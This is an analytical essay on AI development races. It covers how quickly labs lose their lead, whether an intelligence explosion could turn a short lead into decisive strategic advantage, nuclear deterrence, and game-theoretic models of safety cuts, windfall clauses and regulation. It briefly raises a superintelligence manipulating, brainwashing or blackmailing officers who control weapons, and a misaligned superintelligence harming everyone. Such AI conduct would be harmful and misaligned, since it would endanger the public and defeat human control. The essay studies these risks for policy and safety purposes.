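The scientists thought losing was several times more likely than it was. They also expected to lose about three times as many citations as losers really did, or four times as many as losers did in the most similar races. They were this far off even though they compete for a living and can look up each other's citations. In a separate study, Hill and Stein found that this competition led scientists to rush and lowered the quality of their work.

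The result may not fully apply to AI. A second team's protein structure confirms the first team's, so it still has some value. A later author can also cite both papers, whereas a customer who pays for one chatbot may not pay for another. And nobody in the study was competing to hire researchers at million-dollar salaries. Still, the study shows that a race can be intense even when the loser gets nearly half the reward.

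### How long AI laboratories keep a lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Epoch published this finding in July 2026 in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model has led for about seven weeks.

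Laboratories further back aren't very far behind either. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Some Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. The seven-month average is only a rough guide to how long a customer would wait for a free model as good as today's best, because it measures the gap between countries and some Chinese models are not open.

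These figures suggest that a laboratory gains little lasting technical advantage from reaching a given level of ability first. Its rivals can read its published research and hire its staff. They can also train their models on the outputs of its models, as Musk partly admitted xAI had done with OpenAI's.

Leading can still be worth something. The index measures ability, and a company that loses the top score may keep its customers, particularly if they have built their own software around its product. A model also counts as the leader however small its margin, so the lead can change often even though the laboratories' abilities hardly differ. The seven-week figure is for a single model, so a company that replaces its own leading model with a better one stays ahead for longer.

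If a laboratory can lose first place in seven weeks, it may see every week of safety testing as a week in which a rival could pass it. It could also decide that such a brief lead is worth little and take more time over testing. Its choice depends on whether it expects the next lead to be as brief as the others. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage think one of these leads will allow its holder to keep rivals from catching up.

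### How a lead of months could become dominance

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and then criticise the argument that AGI would give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage. According to this argument, AGI could do most or all kinds of work, and its controller could run a great many copies at once. The controller's economy and technology would advance much faster than anyone else's, and the controller could convert this superiority into military power.

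That takes time, and a rival seven months behind would soon have AGI too. The usual reply is that AI will speed up AI research, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. A short early lead could then become a very large one.

Some arithmetic shows how this would work. Suppose that two laboratories follow the same path and one is L months behind the other. When the leader's AI becomes good enough at research, the leader's progress speeds up by a factor of s. The follower reaches the same point L months later. By then the leader is ahead by

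gap = s × L

months of progress at the old pace. With a tenfold speed-up, a lead of seven weeks becomes worth about 16 months of ordinary progress, and a lead of seven months becomes worth almost six years. On the calendar the follower is no further behind than before, but the leader can do much more with the time.

The factor s has to be the speedup of AI research as a whole, so knowing how much faster AI makes programming isn't enough to work out how much a lead is worth. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, while the remaining 20%, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. The seven-month lead is then worth about two years, instead of the roughly six it would be worth if all the work went ten times faster.

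It also matters whether the speed-up lasts. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the leader will slow down first and the follower will close much of the gap, but if each improvement makes the next one easier, s keeps rising and the gap grows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as one of the main uncertainties, noting that adding computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, but that AI might keep finding more efficient ways to train AI.

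### Could the leader stay far enough ahead?

Even a large lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. Progress in AI may be gradual, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing imagine a particular level of AI that beats everything below it. AI at level 30 might allow its owner to dominate a rival stuck at level 15, but not one at level 29. They also cite work on the history of general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Wars require large numbers of weapons, and even a brilliantly designed drone still has to be manufactured.

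The leader would also have to stop others from catching up. A government that had fallen behind could steal the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security. A company at level five can keep out the most determined operations of the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they couldn't reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. A thief would still need the skill and enough chips to run and improve the stolen model.

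The leader might also lose its advantage to sabotage. A state that believed it was about to come under a rival's permanent control would have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres, with missiles if necessary. This makes dominance less likely, but such an attack might start a war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive. AI might strengthen computer security faster than it strengthens hackers, and nobody knows how far governments would go to stop a rival. Their best argument doesn't depend on these questions. A builder has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its AI, and an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. The fast development that would give the builder its advantage also leaves less time for care. This argument won't persuade people who think alignment is easy, though those who agree with Yudkowsky will think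 it settles the matter.

They illustrate their conclusion with a table of payoffs for two countries. At first, a country that races alone gets 4 points, and each gets 3 if neither races. Because of their doubts about dominance, they reduce the 4 to a 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other side does. This is only narrowly true, because in the revised table a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races (1 point instead of 0). If they had reduced the 4 to 3.5, racing would have remained dominant. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and their case against racing relies more on a separate claim, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

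### Nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one great power dominate another, even if it worked perfectly and its owner kept it under control. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

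Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed country can destroy cities without winning a battle, so even a weak one is very dangerous to invade. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but hasn't forced North Korea to give up its nuclear programme. Fearon argues that if AGI made one country enormously rich, that country would be in the same position towards its nuclear-armed rivals as the United States is towards North Korea.

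To escape this, the country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. In a surprise attack, the country would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse.

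An attacker's odds get worse quickly as the number of targets grows. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is about a one in ten chance that at least one survives. A cyberattack might avoid this problem by disabling the whole command system at once. Fearon replies that countries can disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and that disabling a command system would work only temporarily.

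A country that feared a rival's perfect missile shield could deliver its bombs some other way. It could smuggle small devices into the rival's territory, as traffickers do with drugs, or launch them from under the sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

Fearon says that discussion becomes pointless if people can assume AGI has any power that physics allows. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence couldn't do, such as predict a general's coin toss or the outcome of a war. But he makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, and he isn't sure what anyone could do if it could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge of the weapons. This exception is important because people who expect superintelligence to be dangerous often worry about this sort of manipulation.

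Fearon's argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons. Most countries have none, and a laboratory has no such deterrent against another laboratory. He accepts that AGI could help a country win territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or take land that a nuclear-armed opponent didn't consider vital. Being first might therefore be worth a great deal even if it doesn't bring world domination. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals, so his doubts about the value of being first are no reason to think AGI would be safer.

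### The prize that builders believe in

Governments, like laboratories, act on what they believe being first is worth. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders expect to happen when AGI is reached matters more for peace than the actual consequences. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming attack is impossible, a government may strike first if it believes its rival will soon be able to carry one out.

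Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a role-playing exercise in Paris in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers acted out a contest between the United States and China. Both teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring "unimaginable power and riches". Within an hour, the American team had cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' belief in the prize was enough to cause this escalation, though nobody had established what AGI would be worth. A game is weak evidence of what governments would do, but Musk reasoned similarly when he preferred to overestimate DeepMind.

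In markets and in science, people who overestimate the value of being first can check their estimate against past results. Hill and Stein suggest that scientists might worry less about rivals if they knew how little a scientist loses by finishing second. An AI company can likewise see from Epoch's index that no leader since GPT-4 has stayed ahead for long. But neither record shows how much a lead would be worth once AI does most of the research, because nobody has yet finished a race of that kind. Until someone does, builders have to guess, and those who guess highest have the most reason to hurry. Their rivals must then decide whether to keep up, even if they think the prize is much smaller.

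## How a race lowers the level of safety: the basic model

A builder trying to keep up with its rivals can move faster by doing less safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this choice, which many later models of AI races extend. In the model, teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger often grows when the teams know more about each other.

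### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ (mu). Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.

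The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

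The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, because going from no precautions to complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 1, the most capable team possible only ties with a team that has no ability if it takes every precaution and the other takes none. If μ is 4, the same precautions lower the score by only a quarter of the range of capability, so a weak team usually can't make up the difference by skipping them.

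Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, as each trims its precautions a little in response to the others.

### Why the leader can't afford full safety

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The best team is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5.

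If both teams take every precaution, the leader wins and gets 1, while the runner-up gets 0.5. But if the runner-up lowers its safety level to just under 0.8, it gains slightly more than 0.2 in speed and overtakes the leader. It then has almost an 80% chance of succeeding safely, which is worth nearly 0.8. The leader can anticipate this, so it has to cut its own precautions to stay in front.

To find out how far it has to cut them, call the leader's safety level s. The runner-up can win only with a safety level just below s − lead, and winning is then worth about s − lead. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

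s − lead > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > lead/e. The highest safety level the leader can afford is

s = min(1, lead/e)

In the example, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether or not it undercuts the leader. It stays as close behind as it can, with a safety level of 0.2, so the leader can't become any safer without losing the race.

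The runner-up doesn't win, but the threat that it might lowers the leader's safety level from 1 to 0.4. This leaves both teams worse off than if both had taken full precautions. The leader gets 0.4 instead of 1, and the runner-up gets 0.2 instead of 0.5. Both would like to agree on full precautions, but the runner-up would gain by breaking the agreement.

This gets worse as the race gets closer. If the two teams are exactly level, the formula gives a safety level of zero, which makes disaster certain. This holds even if enmity is very low, meaning that each team would be almost as pleased with the other's success as with its own. If only one team took precautions, it would lose to the other, so its care would make no difference.

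### The average risk

The risk in any one race depends on the best team's lead over the second best, which is random. With n teams, the chance that this lead exceeds t is (1 − t/μ)^n, and the average lead is μ/(n + 1).

If e and μ are both 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. Two teams are a third of the range apart on average, so the average safety level is one third and the average risk of disaster is 67%. With five teams, the top two are a sixth of the range apart on average, and the average risk rises to 83%.

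For other values, as long as e is no larger than μ, the average risk is

risk = 1 − [μ/(e(n + 1))] × [1 − (1 − e/μ)^(n+1)]

The first bracket is the average lead divided by enmity. The second corrects for races in which the lead is larger than e, because the leader is already completely safe and a longer lead can't make it safer. If μ is 4 and e is still 1, the risk is 23% for two teams and 45% for five. Capability matters more in these races, so the leads are longer and cutting corners is less useful.

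Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest directing research towards approaches where taking risks gives a team little advantage.

### Enmity

Enmity is easier to change. With two teams and μ at 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims and merge into joint projects.

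Enmity also depends on what a team thinks it would lose by coming second. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey expected to lose 59% of their citations by coming second, but the real loss was 21%. If we treat these figures as rough values of e, then with two teams and μ at 1, the risk is about 20% at an enmity of 0.21 and about 47% at 0.59. If AI companies overestimate the loss from coming second by as much as the biologists did, this mistake alone could more than double the risk.

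Mathematically, e is what a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place, divided by what it loses when its own success turns into a disaster. A founder who thinks the disaster would kill everyone should therefore have a low e, even if he badly wants to win. He will have a high e only if he thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as the disaster. Brockman and Sutskever's letter to Musk, which expressed fear of an "AGI dictatorship", shows that founders can come close to this view.

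### What the teams know

So far every team has known every other team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all the teams face the same decision and choose the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains εes/μ. But in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n, it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster. This costs it ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

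s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. They suspect that they are behind and have little to lose, since they will probably win only by being reckless. A team with capability x chooses

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e at 1, for example, the safety level is half the team's capability. The most capable team always wins in this case, because stronger teams don't use up their whole advantage on precautions.

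The table shows the average risk of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give in each case.

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Five teams, μ = 6, e = 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

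In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's progress. A team in that position may already be well ahead, in which case cutting corners would only add danger to a race it was going to win anyway.

The race is usually most dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance of a close race. With five teams, doubling a large μ roughly halves the risk when capabilities are public, but divides it by 32 when they are private.

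The third row is an exception. Enmity is low there, and most teams have little capability compared with how far precautions would set them back, so teams that know only their own capability tend to take risks. Public information helps because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to slow down.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 knew almost nothing about how capable they were of building AI. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Laboratories today have scaling laws, and they can see from Epoch AI's index how close their rivals are. They still don't know how far away AGI is, but this extra information has probably moved them towards the right of the table.

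### When more teams do not make it worse

With public information, extra teams always increase the risk, because the best two are likely to be closer together. They also increase it when no team has any information, unless precautions stay at their maximum. With more teams, each one wins less often, so it has less to lose by being careless in the races it does win, but it gains as much as before from cutting corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

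But when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in these cases, and five teams are less likely to all be weak. If μ is 1 instead of 6, five teams are more dangerous than two even with private information, because the strongest of them is still weak enough to take risks.

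Armstrong and colleagues' main recommendation is to encourage teams to merge. They see little use in splitting teams up to make a race safer, because this would help only in particular conditions and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other. The model gives some support to the complaint that OpenAI made things more dangerous by becoming a second leading laboratory, because a single team with no rival to undercut it would choose complete safety.

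### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Research doesn't work like this, since a weaker team may have a good idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. If one of two competitors is ahead by d after subtracting its precautions, its chance of winning is

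1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 1, a competitor that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time, so the result is close to a coin toss. At m = 10 it wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, the better competitor always wins, and the leader's safety level becomes lead/e again, as in the original model.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because a competitor has little reason to give up precautions if doing so hardly improves its chances of winning. Luck also affects whether public information is more dangerous than private information. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous only if m is above about 6. At that value, a competitor that is 0.2 ahead wins about 77% of the time. When m is lower, the race is less decisive and public information is safer.

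This happens because luck has its largest effect on close races. Two competitors who know they are level will drop nearly all their precautions if the slightest advantage decides the race, but will keep many of them if the outcome is mostly chance. When competitors know only their own capability, much of the danger comes from those who think they are behind, and a little extra luck changes their behavior less. The race is still at least as safe when competitors know no one's capability, including their own.

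Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 of them and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union openly proved its ability by launching the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States hurried to catch up and launched its own satellite about four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

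A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much surer that they could build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this made speed more valuable and the race more dangerous. Scaling laws may have done the same for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype can make a race more dangerous without any real progress, because competitors cut corners if they believe a small advantage will decide the race.

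### Sharing the prize in advance

If enmity between builders makes a race dangerous, they could reduce that enmity by agreeing beforehand to share the winnings. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise to give away a large part of any enormous future profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

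Suppose that the winner gives a share p of its profits to good causes. The firms like these causes less than they like their own profits, and a number d, from 0 to 1, measures how much less. It works like enmity, so at d = 1 a donation is worth nothing to them. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

e × (1 − p)/(1 − pd)

In the earlier example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 led to a 60% risk. If the firms pledge half the profits and d is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.72, which lowers the risk to 28%. If they pledge about 65%, the leader can be completely safe.

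The leader gains from the 65% pledge even though it gives most of the money away. Without the pledge, its position was worth 0.4, because it would probably cause a disaster and get nothing. With the pledge, its position is worth 0.87, counting the value it places on the donations. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from a clause when the race is most dangerous, and that firms which sign before they know who is ahead will rarely want to leave once they find out.

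The clause would be harder to arrange in practice. In the model it takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal would block it. A leader that is already far enough ahead to be completely safe has no selfish reason to join. The winner might also be powerful enough to ignore its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner could disrupt any legal proceedings.

A pledge of money also does little to reduce the enmity that OpenAI's founders felt. Musk distrusted Google's leaders with the technology itself, and would hardly have trusted them more for promising their profits to charity. Bova and colleagues allow for a prize of market share or economic power, but they assume that the winner can divide it, and it is hard to see how a winner could donate 65% of the control over an AGI.

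### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. In a population of 100 developers, some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others begin safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Developers who ignore safety avoid its cost and work faster by a factor v, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The probability of this setback is p for developers who are unsafe throughout.

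In a short race the final prize is all that matters. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe developers also share it and get it v times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. They would both do better to be safe if (1 − p)v is less than 1, that is, if

p > 1 − 1/v

But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one wins the whole prize. Over one race against each type, the unsafe developer gets one and a half prizes, before allowing for its speed and its setbacks, while the safe developer gets half a prize. This threefold advantage means that safe behaviour takes over only if

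p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If ignoring safety makes development one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, setbacks are so common that developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off if they all chose safety, but those who ignore it win and the others copy them, so regulation helps. Below 33%, they all do better by ignoring safety, and forcing them to be safe would slow down progress that was worth the risk.

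Regulation helps over a wider range when each race has more than two developers, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

In a long race the final prize is too far off to matter much, and developers depend on what they earn in each round. A developer who is one and a half times as fast as its rival gets 60% of the round's revenue instead of the whole prize, so speed is worth much less. Safe behaviour then spreads by itself. Han and colleagues find that if setbacks are rare, developers can even be more careful than is good for them, and a regulator should encourage risk-taking.

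This last result depends on safety being expensive. In Han and colleagues' main example, precautions use up half of what a safe developer earns when it shares a round with another safe developer. They also measure social welfare as the average benefit to the developers. Their results for short races hold even if all the competitors share a setback, but the model still leaves out harm to people outside the race. A disaster that harmed everyone would make safety worthwhile at a much lower value of p. So their finding that regulation can do harm applies better to a company that risks its own money than to a poison banana.

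### Testing the assumptions

In the basic model, only the first AI can cause a disaster, so a dangerous system that a runner-up finishes six months later adds no risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors become less careful if the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, for example because every test of the technology could go wrong. Each competitor is still slowed by its own precautions as much as before, but now gets only part of the benefit. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, enmity is at its maximum and nobody knows anyone's capability, a competitor may choose as little as half the safety that it otherwise would.

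In the basic model, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous, but it can if the loser is still able to act. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a strategic analysis of when countries deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A country that has fallen far behind a bitter enemy may be willing to take more risks.

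In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams choose a safety level once, at the same time. AI laboratories release new models every few months and can change course after seeing what their rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that a model with a single choice can't capture this. A firm that sees its rival stop may be willing to stop too, so information can make a race safer in a way that the basic model omits. Teams in the basic model also can't stay out of the race, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets countries pause.

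The model assumes that safety only slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, argued that developers have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work in the real world at all. OpenAI's training on human feedback, which also improved its products, is an example. Developers would keep such precautions even in a race, so the safety level would never fall to zero, as it does in the model when two teams are tied.

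This comfort depends on which failures customers notice. They will avoid a chatbot that insults them, so a company has a commercial reason to fix it. They are much less likely to notice a flaw that would become dangerous only in a far more capable system, so removing it may bring the company no sales. The model fits work on this second kind of flaw better, and that work also matters most for a shared hazard.

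### Why the percentages are not forecasts

Nobody has measured μ or e for the AI industry, and it isn't clear how anyone would. They would have to express talent, money and computer chips on a single scale, and then work out how much of that scale complete safety would use up. Armstrong and colleagues show how the risk changes across a range of values without claiming that any of them is correct. They also assume that all capabilities between 0 and μ are equally likely, which simplifies the formulas but has no evidence behind it.

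The percentages are also high partly because of the assumption that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Yudkowsky might accept this for superintelligence, but many AI researchers would not. Suppose instead that such a team had only a 10% chance of causing one, and that precautions reduced this chance in proportion.

If the lead is still 0.2 and enmity is still 0.5, the runner-up now risks much less by being reckless and will undercut the leader at almost any opportunity. The leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, the highest level at which a rival starting 0.2 behind can't win even by abandoning every precaution. That is half the leader's safety level in the original example, but the chance of disaster is 8% instead of 60%.

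## Does a larger shared danger stop the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team builds and chooses only how careful to be. Other published models also let teams stay out. In some of these, a larger danger keeps teams out, but in others the size of the disaster has no effect on the race. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how much danger a builder adds when its rival is already building.

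### Racing and having a reason to race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) points out that people can race without a good reason. Many people are building AI very fast and say they are racing, but that doesn't mean going fast is in their interest. She compares them to chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but that is a bad strategy for anyone who came to win a prize.

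Builders use the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to other people, because winning is so important. They also use it to justify giving up on coordination, because they presume that their rivals are committed to winning. Grace argues that both justifications hold only if racing is the best selfish strategy, and that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that it is.

To distinguish behavior from incentives, she imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy agents. A city that sees its neighbors hauling horses inside learns nothing about what the horses contain.

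The Trojan horse comparison works best when each builder endangers only itself. Soldiers hidden in one city's horse attack that city, so a neighboring city that leaves its own horse outside is safe. The more soldiers the neighbor fears are in its horse, the more reason it has to leave the horse there. A misaligned superintelligence would harm the neighbors too, so a builder deciding whether to stay out of the race has to compare the danger of joining with the danger of staying out.

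### A game with two builders

Suppose two builders each decide whether to build or stay out. If neither builds, both get 0. A builder values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's safe win at 0.2, because some of the benefits would spread. In a disaster, each gets −D, so D = 9 means a disaster is nine times as bad for a builder as its own safe win is good.

The chance of disaster is 10% if only one builds and 15% if both build, perhaps because they hurry. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. A lone builder has a 90% chance of winning safely and a 10% chance of disaster, so its average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1D. The table shows a builder's average payoff in each situation.

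| | Payoff | D = 2 | D = 5 | D = 8 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.9 − 0.1D | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| It stays out, rival builds | 0.18 − 0.1D | −0.02 | −0.32 | −0.62 | −0.82 |
| Both build | 0.51 − 0.15D | 0.21 | −0.24 | −0.69 | −0.99 |

When D is below 3.4, racing is dangerous, but it still leaves both builders better off on average than if nobody built.

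When D is between 3.4 and 6.6, the two builders are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. At D = 5, if its rival stays out, a builder gets 0.40 by building and 0 by staying out. If its rival builds, it gets −0.24 by building and −0.32 by staying out. So both build and get −0.24, although they would each get 0 if both stayed out.

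When D is between 6.6 and 9, one rival builds and the other stands aside. At D = 8, building alone still brings a small gain of 0.10, but it exposes the other rival to an average loss of 0.62. That rival would lose even more by building too. Each would prefer to be the one that builds, so each has a reason to commit early and publicly. If they must choose at the same time and can't agree on who gives way, in equilibrium each builds with a probability of 59%, and both build about a third of the time.

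Above 9, neither builds, because each would lose by building even if its rival stayed out. In this version of the game, a large enough danger stops the race without a treaty.

### When the second builder adds no danger

The chance of disaster might stay at 10% when the second builder joins if the first superintelligence could stop any later one from doing harm. The payoff when both build would then be 0.54 − 0.1D.

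If its rival is building, a builder can now expect 0.54 − 0.1D from joining the race and 0.18 − 0.1D from staying out. The D terms cancel, so joining is better by 0.36 whether D is 1 or 1 million. The builder faces the same chance of the same disaster either way, but joining gives it a chance to win.

D still matters when the rival holds back, because a builder then gains from building only if D is below 9. So when D is above 9, "nobody builds" and "both build" are both stable. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase rabbits if they doubt the others will stay.

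Grace asks whether knowing that other cities are pulling Trojan horses through their gates is reason enough to do the same. A builder who thinks it would add no danger of its own has reason enough to race if its rival is racing, even though both would be better off if neither did.

A larger danger still helps builders avoid the bad outcome, because they can hold back even when they are quite suspicious of each other. At D = 10, a builder will go ahead if it thinks there is more than a 22% chance that its rival will. At D = 20 the chance has to be above 75%, and at D = 100 above 96%.

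The two versions of the game differ by a few percentage points of added risk. If the second builder raises the risk from 10% to less than 13.75%, both outcomes are stable for some values of D. If it raises the risk further, no value of D makes both stable. If each builder had its own independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk would be 19%, and nobody would join a rival once D passed 3.4. So a builder deciding whether to join a race needs to know how much risk it would add, which may be very little even if the technology is extremely dangerous.

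A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyses a similar game in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If W is the value of winning, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds

W/(W + D)

This threshold is 10% if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the example above, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post uses the formula to dispute a commentator's claim that an agreement not to build would be feasible only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%. That claim is true only if a disaster is no worse than a win is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

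A reader of the post questioned the ratio, because getting superintelligence soon might decide whether the person making the decision dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who believes this may put W so high that even a 10% risk leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma. Another exchange under the post relaxes the assumption that only the winner's AI matters. If the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, then at high enough risks each side prefers to pause whatever the other does, as in the first version of the game when D is above 9.

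### How the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that a shared catastrophe has no deterrent effect, however large it is. In his model, whichever of two countries deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each country D. The payoffs are

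leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. A country prefers leading to following as soon as

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

and D has disappeared from the condition. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the prize has to be larger:

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In this region, a country deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

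For example, suppose the follower gets nothing, AGI has a 90% chance of being aligned, and deployment costs 0.09. With D at 0, each country deploys if the prize is worth more than 0.1. That threshold rises to 1.1 when D is 9 and to 10.1 when D is 90.

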